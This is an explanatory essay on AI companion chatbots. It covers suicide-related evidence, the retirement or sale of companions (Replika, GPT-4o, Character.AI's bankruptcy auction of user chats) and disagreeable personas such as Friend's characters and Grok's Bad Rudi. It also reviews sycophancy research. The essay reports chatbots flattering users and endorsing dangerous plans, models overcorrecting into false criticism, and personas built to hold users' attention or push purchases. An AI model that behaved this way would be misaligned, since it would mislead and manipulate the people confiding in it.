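Many people mention suicide to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in the same report that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Zhang and colleagues examined chats donated by Character.AI users and found suicidal thoughts in 18% of the chats in which people disclosed the most, though some of these may have been role-play. Some people in a group this large will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes. Someone's use of a chatbot before their death therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed, although what it wrote may give good reason to think so.

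Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika and reported in 2024 that 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so the students were less likely to be saying what was expected of them. The accounts are also believable because even a short delay can help a suicidal crisis pass.

These reports have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because nobody knows what the students would have done without Replika. The survey could reach only people who were alive and still using the app, and lawsuits mostly come from families who have lost someone, so subtracting the known deaths from the reported rescues would be meaningless. Both kinds of report are still useful for deciding what to test. The students' accounts suggest that simply refusing to discuss suicide could remove something that helps.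 The chats in the lawsuits suggest that companies can't rely on a warm character to stop agreeing when it should.

Researchers can't ethically leave suicidal people with a chatbot they expect to do harm, but they can compare two responses that experts consider safe. For example, a company could randomly assign users to a companion that only shows a helpline number or to one that also offers to help them write to someone they trust. It could then measure how many people in each group contact someone and, with their consent, ask them a week later whether they are safe.

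## What happens when a companion is changed or shut down

People who rely on a companion also rely on the company that runs it, which can change the companion overnight for all its users, sell it or switch it off. In trials, people felt some sadness when a month of short conversations ended. The cases below include users who had talked to the same character for much longer, but researchers mostly had to study these cases through forum posts and surveys.

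### Replika in 2023

In early February 2023, Replika characters that had taken part in erotic role-play with paying users began to refuse it or change the subject. Luka gave no warning and later explained the change as a safety measure. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Users kept their companion's avatar, name and chat history, but many wrote that the companion was gone. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

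In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues compared forum posts from before and after the update, then ran experiments to test their explanation for users' reactions. After the update, users often wrote as if a different character had replaced their companion. The more strongly people felt that the companion's identity had changed, the more they mourned the original and the less they valued the "new" one. In further studies, active users of companion apps said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of various other products.

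"Mourning" here refers to what people wrote or how they answered questions, not to a diagnosis of grief. The forum probably attracted the most upset users, some of whom were angry about losing a feature they had paid for. But the finding about identity is still informative because Luka hadn't deleted any memories. A companion can seem like a stranger if it behaves differently, even when it still knows everything about its user.

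In March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version. Newer users didn't get this option.

People react differently to losing a companion completely. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023. Some were indifferent, and others grieved as if for a person. Some tried to rebuild their companion in another app.

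A companion that has changed may be harder to give up than one that is gone. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of posts in companion communities, found that users who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck trying to repair the character. Psychologists call a loss without a clear end "ambiguous loss", a term first used for families of missing people. Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, although they may have left because they were already ready to. Users could grieve even when they knew the companion was a program, like one who wrote, "I know she was just lines of code", and still felt broken.

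### The retirement of GPT-4o

Many people had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, although it wasn't sold as one. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and many complained that the new model was colder. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

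In a 2026 paper, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o protest. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others described it as a unique companion. Lai found that the lack of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts show what angered people who were already protesting, but not how many ChatGPT users felt the same or how long their distress lasted.

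In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people, and the share was low partly because free users could no longer select GPT-4o. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

### Two closures with a month's notice

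The makers of Dot, a small companion app, gave users more time. Futurism's *Farewell, My Beloved* reports that they announced the closure a month before the app went offline on 5 October 2025, so that people could save their chats and say goodbye. The founders acknowledged that many users would lose "a friend, confidante, and companion".

Character.AI made a much larger cut later that month, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. On 29 October, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). Until then, it limited their daily chat hours, and it gave them lists of other forums for teenagers and of mental health services, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. It also consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely and gave users time to download their chats, according to Newser's *Teens Are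 Mourning Their AI Chatbots*.

Even so, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that the ban could lead some children to self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to alert the public. In *More than a Chatbot*, Bryant (2025) writes that ConnectSafely's young advisers predicted "waves of grief, confusion, and even anger". We can't tell from these predictions how many teenagers suffered, or whether gradually reducing their hours made the loss easier.

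### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Less than a year later, adult users faced the same possibility. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, after months of losses. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, but would otherwise close it.

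Disney made the opening bid in Character.AI's bankruptcy, offering $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. This "stalking horse" bid set a minimum for other bidders to beat. Disney didn't bid for the app, so its offer alone would not have kept anyone's companion running. Character.AI estimated its debts at between $50 million and $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

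A month later, on 14 November, the company chose a $10 million cash offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered the day before, as the opening bid for the app itself (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI at first asked the court to keep the firm's financial backer confidential. It then named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

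At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand, the AI models and the user accounts with a package worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal also includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, which a buyer would need to keep the characters running. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million.

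As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, a second firm, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app instead.

Character.AI offered its adult users little support during these changes. In its October announcement, the company linked to a page of help resources, reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and promised to try to warn subscribers before changing paid features. Subscriptions kept renewing at the usual price, although nobody could promise that the service would last.

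### Who gets the chats

The chats would help a buyer keep the app's users, but they also contain things those users would never want a stranger to read, including discussions of self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. One such character told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors.

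Two days after the bankruptcy filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. They set out nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. The model contract that the company published for buyers in November included none of these conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The judge could still add such conditions to the order approving the sale.

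The states won an independent review of any sale of users' data. Oregon's Department of Justice announced on 18 November that the court would appoint a "consumer privacy ombudsman" to carry it out (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The ombudsman advises the judge but can't block a sale.

In late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the offer from Smirks and Pangs and asked the court to reject its terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They cited the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" in Character.AI's privacy policy. Under the proposed deal, the buyer wouldn't have to follow that policy. It could also ignore requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The deal didn't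 restrict resale of the data either.

The company has since met part of this demand. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* promises that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' accounts and chats will move with the app so they can continue where they left off. The company denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer, and says the new owner is committed to its privacy standards.

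A commitment in a blog post is weaker than a condition in a court order, which the states could ask the court to enforce. The promise about minors also seems narrower than what the states want. They object to the sale of any chats that users wrote as minors, but someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 no longer has an under-18 account. The company would also find it hard to exclude children who gave a false age. It doesn't say in the announcement whether it will delete the children's chats that it doesn't transfer.

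Removing the chats might not remove everything the company learned from them. Jones argues that Character.AI may have built its models partly on data it had no right to collect, and wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows how the models were made. The company would keep losing millions of dollars a month during a pause, so a long one could force it to close. Adults who want to keep their companions therefore have a reason to want a quick sale, even if they also want stricter terms.

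### What users can take with them

Users can usually save parts of a companion's persona and history, but not the model behind it.

| Part of the companion | What a user may be able to keep | What they usually lose |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Any description they wrote or can read | Instructions that the company or another user keeps hidden |
| History | Exported chats and copies of visible memories | Deleted messages and hidden layers of memory |
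| Model | Nothing, unless the company releases it | The character's particular way of responding |

Character.AI and ChatGPT both let users export their chats, though OpenAI warns that an export can't recover chats the user has already deleted. A user could give an exported history to another app, but its character's answers might still feel wrong, as Replika's did in 2023. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users kept their conversations but could no longer continue them with the same model.

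Letting users keep the same model would solve this, but companies rarely do. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise that people could keep talking to them. *You can't rent continuity* (EshAlora, 2026), a personal essay about the bankruptcy, argues that companion services sell constancy, which customers can't really get from something they rent. A person who runs an openly available model on their own computer can keep it unchanged, but this takes some technical skill and leaves them without the company's safeguards.

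### How to end a companion service

A responsible closure would begin with notice. Users of Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in August 2025 got none, while Dot's users and Character.AI's teenagers got about a month. A month is enough to download chats and tell someone about the loss, but nobody has tested whether it is enough for a person who has confided in little else. The company should also say whether the change is final, since false hope can keep people trying to repair a character that isn't coming back.

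Exports should include the persona description and stored memories as well as the messages, in a form another app can read. Before a sale, the company should tell users who the buyer is and give them time to delete everything. A stricter rule would let the company transfer only the chats of users who agree. Many people never answer such requests, so their chats would not be transferred. This would protect users who have forgotten their accounts, but it would make the business worth less to a buyer.

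A gradual ending could reduce daily use in steps, as Character.AI did for teenagers, and give users a chance to say goodbye. The character's last messages should not plead with users to stay or imply that they are abandoning it. The character could encourage a user to contact a particular friend they have mentioned, which may help more than a general list of services. People with no one to contact would need help from a person, which costs money.

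A failing company has the least money for any of this. Running Character.AI for even one more month for its users' sake would have been expensive. So companies would need to build the export tools and set aside money for a closure while they are still doing well.

### When the old model is unsafe

Keeping a model available to spare users grief can also do harm. OpenAI made GPT-4o even more flattering in April 2025, and several families and users have since blamed the model in court for deaths and delusions. If a model endorses dangerous plans, it has more opportunities to do so the longer it stays available. A death that results is permanent, whereas most people recover from grief.

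Keeping the old version only for people who are attached to it doesn't avoid this problem. Luka restored the earlier Replika for existing users in March 2023, and OpenAI similarly brought GPT-4o back for paying users. This spares the people who would miss the model most, but they may also be the most likely to follow its bad advice. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model. Users noticed and objected, because the personality they knew could disappear just when they brought up something painful.

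How quickly a company should withdraw a model depends on the danger. If the model is helping people to plan suicide, the company should withdraw it at once and have people ready to help users who are distressed. If it merely flatters too much, giving users a few weeks' notice adds little risk. In either case, the company can let users keep their chat history, because removing a model doesn't require deleting it. The company should also publish its evidence of harm. An old model may cost more to run than its replacement, so without that evidence users can't tell whether safety was the real reason for retiring it.

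## Companions that argue, tease or insult

Most of the characters that people have mourned were warm and agreeable. A few companies offer a disagreeable mode, a persona or setting that makes the chatbot argue, criticise, tease or insult. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) distinguish three types of antagonism in *Antagonistic AI*. An adversarial system competes against the user, as in a game only one of them can win. An argumentative system opposes the user's beliefs or ideas, and a personal one attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. The types can overlap, but a chatbot can also insult a user's appearance while agreeing with all their opinions.

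### Friend's troubled characters

In July 2024, Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, described the company's listening pendant as supportive and validating (MacRumors, *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship*, 2024). By December, the company's website was pairing visitors with characters in crisis. *Friend's AI chatbots have issues* (Robison, 2024) describes "James", a character who had just found out that his girlfriend was leading a double life. When Robison made fun of him, he swore at her. Her colleague taunted another character, who had been mugged, and after a burst of insults the chat ended with a notice that the character had blocked him.

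The AI characters could permanently block users. "It's intentionally designed so that the AI can reject you, too," Schiffmann said in The Spectator's *Can an AI friend solve the loneliness epidemic?* The interviewer met characters including a taxi driver with a sad sexual history and a model addicted to opiates, and called the result a "traumagotchi". One character called the interviewer rude for not engaging with its problems.

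The pendant reached buyers in 2025. Kylie Robison and Boone Ashworth tested it for Wired in *I Hate My Friend* and found its commentary "snarky and unhelpful". The company was advertising it as "your closest confidant", and its New York subway posters read "I'll never bail on dinner plans" (Fortune, 2025).

The current version, Friend 2.0, came out on 30 July 2026 and speaks aloud. It costs $249, plus $9.99 a month for memory beyond the last 30 days, according to Popa (2026), in *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*. Each pendant has a randomly assigned personality that the buyer can't change. The company also pledges that updates will never fundamentally change a companion, so buyers can't expect one to fix an unpleasant personality.

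*Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) describes an advertisement in which a young woman confides that she keeps thinking about another woman, and her pendant tells her, "It's not bad to be gay." Friend sells emotional support through a character that may turn out to be snide, and charges a subscription for longer memory. This comes close to offering both comfort and disagreement, but buyers can't choose which they get. According to the newsletter *Lonely Hearts Club*, Schiffmann shut down the web chatbot, so the 2024 characters are probably gone.

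### Grok's insulting panda

xAI lets users choose how Grok behaves. In February 2025, it added voice personalities, including one called "Unhinged". The AI researcher Riley Goodside kept interrupting it and telling it to yell louder until it screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and hung up, according to TechRadar's *Grok 3's voice mode is unhinged, and that's the point*. The same menu included an "Unlicensed Therapist".

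xAI added companions to Grok on 14 July 2025. Rudi is a cartoon red panda who tells children's stories, but adults can switch him to "Bad Rudi", who swears and insults them. xAI presents Bad Rudi more as a joke than as emotional support. The same menu includes Ani, a devoted girlfriend character who answered almost everything with affection and innuendo when Tom's Guide tested her for *I tried Grok's new companion feature*.

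Even Bad Rudi is meant to care about the user. An unofficial profile, TechDevNotes' *Rudi*, describes him as a "Loyal Best Bro" who mocks users' looks. One of his typical lines calls the user's effort lame, then compliments them by asking, "where is the LEGEND I KNOW!"

Grok still offered Bad Rudi in early 2026, according to the blog post *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), and xAI brought the companions to Android that March. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* notes that users who give an age under 18 get only Good Rudi, a restriction minors can avoid by lying about their age.

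### Blunt advisers and bullies that users write

The dating app LoveActually.ai has a narrower version of this kind of companion, called Astute Kitty. Its maker, Anna R, explains in *Dev Debate* that the persona puts "rational critique" ahead of "emotional safety" and points out when people's dating standards don't match their own profiles. This is mostly argumentative antagonism, since it criticizes users' expectations, but some users took it personally.

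General-purpose assistants have milder settings. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a sarcastic "Cynic" personality in August 2025 and renamed it "Cynical" that November. In October 2025, Microsoft added "Real Talk" to its Copilot assistant, an optional style that challenges the user's assumptions. Neither company built these settings for companionship, but people who confide in the assistants can use them.

On Character.AI, users create the disagreeable characters, including bullies and "toxic" partners. A user can pick a bully in order to stand up to him, or a jealous boyfriend because the story is exciting. The characters' labels give some warning of what to expect, which visitors to Friend in 2024 didn't have.

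### How developers make a chatbot disagreeable

The simplest method is to write instructions, as Anna R did for Astute Kitty. Grok's website accidentally exposed similar instructions for several personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes those for a "crazy conspiracist", which end, "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." The instructions for a comedian include "WHATEVER IT TAKES TO SURPRISE THE HUMAN", according to MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*. These personas are designed to engage and surprise users rather than correct them, and a model can do that without ever telling a user that they are wrong.

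At Friend, Schiffmann set some basic parameters, and a language model expanded them into a life story. Blocking presumably needed separate software to close the chat, because a language model only produces text.

Developers can also add example exchanges to the prompt, such as the message "I'm going to text my ex again" with the reply "You've told me twice that this leaves you miserable. What's different tonight?" A few such pairs can show the model the difference between criticising a plan and humiliating a person, which is hard to define in a rule. However, they make the prompt longer, so each reply costs more.

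Training changes the model itself. A developer can collect thousands of blunt replies and adjust the model to produce similar ones, or ask raters to reward well-founded criticism. Training should produce more lasting behavior than written instructions, but it requires more data and a model the developer can modify. Instructions are easier to move between models, which matters for a product like Friend, which has used models from Anthropic, Meta and Google at different times. However, the same instructions may produce a gentler character on the new model.

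### Why the persona slips back into agreement

An instruction to be disagreeable works against the model's training to please people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would normally endorse a user's bad plan 98% of the time, so the odds of disagreement are 1 to 49. An instruction to be blunt might multiply those odds by 100, to 100 to 49, and the model would then disagree about 67% of the time. If the instruction's influence weakened to a factor of 10, the odds would be 10 to 49, and the model would disagree about 17% of the time. In this way, a persona can seem convincingly blunt at first and become agreeable without anyone changing its instructions.

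The instruction's influence can weaken as a conversation grows. Even if the app repeats the instruction with every message, it becomes a small part of a text made up mostly of friendly exchanges, and the model tends to continue being friendly. Users can also ask for a different manner, which worked well on instructed models in simulations by Kirk and colleagues.

Repeated objections also make a persona more likely to give in eventually. If it has a 95% chance of holding its position each time the user objects, its chance of holding it through 20 objections is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Once it gives in, the concession becomes part of the conversation, and later replies are likely to build on it.

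The company can also soften the character. On the day the companions launched, Elon Musk wrote that he was tuning Rudi "to be less scary and more funny", according to Console & PC Gaming. One fan who liked Rudi's "sass" asked Musk not to weaken the character too much.

Tone and substance can change separately, so a persona may keep swearing after it stops disagreeing. A developer could test for this by presenting the same bad plan at the start of a conversation and again after 50 messages, then scoring the persona's position and rudeness separately. The test would also need to include good plans, because a model that opposes everything is no better at judging plans than one that approves of everything. When Cai and colleagues told Meta's Llama 2 to be antagonistic, it called quitting smoking "a stupid idea".

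### Countering flattery and giving users a choice

The most serious reason for a disagreeable mode is that ordinary companions disagree too little. Juneja and Lomidze used software to label the main emotion in each of Replika's replies to their simulated users. Curiosity accounted for 39.8% and caring for 20.7%, while anger, annoyance and disgust each made up less than 1%. Disapproval was also nearly absent, even though many of these users were describing dangerous behaviour, and a companion that never disapproves can't warn them about it. Users who want criticism may have to ask for it explicitly, and a ready-made disagreeable persona saves them from working out how.

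Anna R makes the same argument about dating, where she believes politeness was hurting her users. Strong evidence shows that flattery can hurt people, but not that they need rudeness. Someone who replied to her post put the goal better, as "just AI that doesn't lie to be nice".

Nearly half the participants in the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred a less agreeable chatbot. That supports offering users a choice, but those participants weren't asking for insults.

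### Conflict as a way to hold attention

Defending Friend's troubled characters, Schiffmann told Robison that if a chatbot opens with "Hey, what's up?", "you don't really know what to talk about". A character who has just lost their job gives the user something to ask about and a role to play. The user may then come back to learn what happened, as people do with a television series.

Anna R reports that retention among LoveActually.ai's test users rose after the change because "people love the drama". Her claim is a reason to test whether bluntness keeps customers, but it doesn't show that it does. She gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, so the rise could have come from another change to the app or a different mix of users. She also received complaints that the AI had hurt people's feelings.

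The evidence from Friend is no better. Schiffmann said his most active users talked for ten hours or more at a time, though he admitted he couldn't talk to the characters for hours himself. Friend also had only about 10,000 users in late 2024, when Character.AI had 3.5 million daily users. A heated exchange can also look like engagement when the user is about to leave, as in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

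Friend had a direct financial reason to keep these conversations going. Schiffmann said the characters were persuading users to buy about ten pendants a day in total. He also considered having them recommend other products, although he called combining persuasion with companionship "the most subtly dangerous industry there is".

### Approval that the user has to earn

Praise is worth more when it isn't automatic. Suppose half of someone's poems are good. If a companion praises 95% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones, its praise tells the writer nothing. If another companion praises 60% of the good poems and 10% of the bad ones, the chance that a poem it praises is good is

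0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%

The second companion gives less praise, but the writer can learn from it.

Friend's characters blocked people who were unkind or unsympathetic to them, not people whose ideas were bad. Schiffmann thinks that blocking "makes you respect the AI more", but users could learn to earn the characters' approval without learning anything about their own poems, jobs or relationships. He also hopes that nurturing an AI will teach people to nurture themselves better, but he has offered no data on this, and they might only get better at calming the chatbot.

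### Does friction feel more human?

A human friend can take offence, have a bad day or leave. "Relationships aren't always unconditional love," Schiffmann told The Spectator. "That would be boring." On this view, a character that can't reject anyone will always seem like a product, and users will treat a character with more care if they know it can reject them.

It does seem to work on some people, at least briefly. Robison called one character's angry reply "surprisingly human", but she still thought of Friend as "just another AI" afterwards. No one has published an experiment comparing Friend's characters with and without the ability to block, so the only evidence for this reason is Schiffmann's word and a few reviewers' impressions.

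Letting a character block someone also puts the user at more risk than the company, because the company can generate another character at almost no cost, while the user loses whatever they had built with the first. When The Spectator asked about teenagers who might be devastated by being blocked, Schiffmann defended the feature by saying, "That possibility is what makes you care about it."

### Entertainment and publicity

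Rudeness can simply be funny. Musk has promoted Grok's Unhinged mode as holiday entertainment, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays*. Humour may also make criticism easier to take. Cai and colleagues found that insults were more bearable when they were funny, and participants in their design workshop also favoured sarcastic systems.

Outrageous replies also bring a chatbot publicity, because people share the worst ones. Schiffmann has been open about wanting a reaction. After New Yorkers defaced his subway posters, he said, "People don't vandalize an irrelevant ad, right?" (Gizmodo, *Embattled AI Startup 'Friend' Pivots to Website*).

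It is hard to tell how much business this attention brought. By late September 2025, 434 people had activated a pendant by sending it at least one message. Schiffmann later claimed 200,000 users for the website, but his count included people who had only written "Hi". The posters also drew criticism for what they promised, so the publicity doesn't show that people wanted a disagreeable companion.

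### The argument for antagonistic AI

Cai and colleagues offer a more careful defence than any of the companies do. They argue that developers have confused being safe with being polite and obedient, partly because companies want to avoid discomfort and criticism. They point out that people often seek out difficulty in sport, debate, education and some kinds of therapy. They suggest that antagonistic AI could have seven benefits: resilience, emotional release, entertainment, personal or collective growth, self-reflection, better ideas and social bonding.

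The three researchers first tried such systems on themselves. One system, "Debbie Downer", harshly criticised every idea they gave it, and one researcher found it useful enough to keep using for brainstorming. In the "Yes & Game", the player has to agree creatively with the system's insults. The game is meant to help people face what they dislike about themselves.

In another test, one of the researchers described a personal difficulty. The antagonistic chatbot replied, in effect, that the researcher had better things to do, and the researcher put down the phone and did something else. The ordinary GPT-4 expressed sympathy and listed suggestions, which kept the researcher talking longer without relieving the distress. This is one person's experience, but it complicates Schiffmann's theory that conflict holds attention, because a dismissive reply can give someone a reason to stop talking,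 even if a character with an unsolved problem gives them a reason to continue.

The team then held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people, recruited mostly through universities, designed hypothetical systems. One would scold users who were about to overspend on takeaway food. Another would help young LGBTQ+ people prepare to come out by playing relatives who react badly. The workshop produced no evidence that such systems work, and the researchers acknowledge that controlled studies are still needed. The lack of evidence for the benefits was also one of the main objections GPT-4 generated when they asked it to attack their draft.

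### Consent, context and framing

In this account, antagonism can help only with consent, context and framing. Consent means that users choose it after a thorough briefing, control how far it goes and can stop at any time. Context means considering their state of mind and situation, since a remark that helps one day may hurt on another. Framing means giving the antagonism a clear purpose or story, such as practice for a difficult conversation. The table applies these conditions to two of the products.

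| Condition | Friend's website in 2024 | Bad Rudi |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Visitors got a random character in crisis and couldn't adjust it | Users choose him and can switch to Good Rudi |
| Context | Schiffmann called users "very emotionally vulnerable" but kept permanent blocking | xAI limits him to adults but relies on the age users give |
| Framing | The company avoided the word "AI" because it "ruins the immersion" | He is obviously a comic character |

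Bad Rudi does better, mainly because a foul-mouthed cartoon panda is hard to mistake for a sincere judge of a user's worth. But a user who chose him once may not want the same jokes on the night of a breakup. Cai and colleagues recommend asking users whether they are in the right state of mind, offering a debrief afterwards and keeping the attacks within what the user agreed to. Someone who asks for harsh criticism of a business plan hasn't agreed to insults about their identity.

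These conditions conflict with Schiffmann's idea of a companion. Cai and colleagues suspect that antagonism helps because users are ultimately in control, as in a role-play they can stop. Schiffmann thinks rejection matters because users can't control it, and a block they could switch off would lose its force. To make users fear losing a companion they care about, a company would have to take away the control that makes it reasonably safe to practise being rejected.

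## Whether a disagreeable mode protects the user

A disagreeable mode can change a chatbot's tone (how kindly or harshly it speaks), its stance (whether it agrees with the user on the substance) and its involvement (whether it seeks a bond or keeps its distance). People who switch it on may hope for honesty, but they first notice a different way of speaking. Only a change of stance gives the user a reason to drop a bad plan, although tone and involvement may affect whether the user listens.

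### One resignation, four replies

A user tells their companion app that they are going to resign before bed because their manager has taken credit for their work again. The app has a note from earlier chats that the user has one month's rent saved and no other job. Resigning that night is a poor plan, even though the user's anger is reasonable.

| Tone | Agrees with the plan | Disagrees with the plan |
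|---|---|---|
| Kind | "You deserve so much better. Send it tonight. I'm proud of you." | "That was unfair, and anyone would be angry. But you have one month's rent and no offer. Don't send it tonight." |
| Harsh | "Finally, doormat. Send it, or admit you're a coward." | "Resign with one month's rent in the bank? Brilliant. Go to bed, you idiot." |

The harsh agreement is as sycophantic as the kind one, because it insults the user without questioning the plan. It may do more damage by making waiting until morning look cowardly. A user who chose the mode to escape flattery might also take the rudeness as a sign of honest judgement. Both disagreeing replies mention the money, but the harsh one also insults the user, who might send the letter in response.

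Any of the four replies could also encourage a bond with the companion. The harsh disagreement might continue, "I'm the only one who tells you the truth", which ties the user to the companion. It might instead ask whether a colleague saw what the manager did, which points the user to someone else who could help. Bad Rudi, the "Loyal Best Bro" who mocks his users, also combines insults with friendship. Knox and colleagues list high attachment anxiety among the potentially harmful traits of companions and also discuss jealousy, and a companion can show either without being kind. They present the effects of these traits as hypotheses, not findings.

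### Can tone and stance change separately?

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it can give a better answer, from sycophantic praise, such as "You are fantastic". According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), there is evidence that the two are separable inside language models. A developer could therefore remove the compliments from a model that still agrees with users' false claims.

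Ordinary instructions tend to change a chatbot's flattery and agreement together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model rated chatbot conversations separately for flattery and agreement on nine-point scales. Telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised both ratings in every task. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people who rated a chatbot's replies as more empathetic also tended to rate them as more sycophantic. A user may therefore assume that a chatbot that lacks warmth is unbiased.

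One experiment suggests that this assumption is risky. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans each discussed driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot, which either took their side or gave both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. When the chatbot was complimentary, people found it less authentic if it took their side (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it gave both sides (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it took their side (4.09) than if it gave both sides (3.71). People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more.

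Removing the flattery may therefore make agreement more convincing, the opposite of what someone who chooses a blunt mode wants. The evidence for this is only moderately strong, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the two styles 4.97 and 4.81 for how complimentary they were. Sun and Wang deliberately left out a hostile tone, partly because companies train commercial chatbots to avoid hostility. That is true of most assistants but not of Bad Rudi, so we don't know whether an insulting chatbot that takes the user's side would seem even more authentic.

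### What a critical instruction changes in the model

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) provide the best evidence that a disagreeable persona can change a model's stance. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, they gave 13 small, openly available models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. The less agreeable personas agreed with the user less often in nine models, but slightly more often in the largest of the 13.

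Nearly every persona also made Llama 3.1 agree less often. It agreed with 36% of the opinions as a plain assistant, but with an average of 5% across all the personas. However, Shah and colleagues counted any agreement as sycophantic, even when the opinion was reasonable, so a persona that rejected every opinion would get a perfect score.

Tests of what happens to correct judgements had less encouraging results. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared a model's judgement with the one it gives when it doesn't know the user's position. Telling the model not to be sycophantic had little effect on a small Qwen model and made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that a similar instruction lowered, by up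 to 6.5 percentage points, the rate at which users' mistakes turned correct answers into wrong ones. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without step-by-step reasoning, the instruction also replaced about a fifth of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty.

Memory can make an instruction to be disagreeable much stronger than the user intended. For *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) wrote messages in the voice of users who had suffered because someone reassured them instead of correcting them, for example before an exam they then failed. Five recent Claude models wrote notes about these users, then read the notes at the start of a new session and judged 40 sound arguments. Without the notes, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of the arguments, but with them, four of the five claimed to find flaws in 46% to 65%. Notes about users who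 had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, making all five models favour the user's weaker poems more often.

These were arguments, poems and mathematical proofs, not decisions about jobs. But people who have been hurt by flattery are likely to want a critical companion, and the same overcorrection would make its warnings less informative. If half of a user's plans are bad and a companion objects to 90% of the bad ones but only 4% of the good ones, a plan it objects to has about a 96% chance of being bad. If it also objects to 60% of the good plans, that chance falls to 60%, and the user would learn to ignore its objections.

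A useful critic also has to change its mind when given good reasons. If the user in the example adds that they signed a contract with another employer this morning, resigning becomes sensible, and a persona told to disagree would be wrong to keep doing so. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, warn that methods for stopping a model from giving in to pressure can also stop it from responding to evidence. They argue that developers should aim for selectivity, so that the model resists pressure but still accepts evidence.

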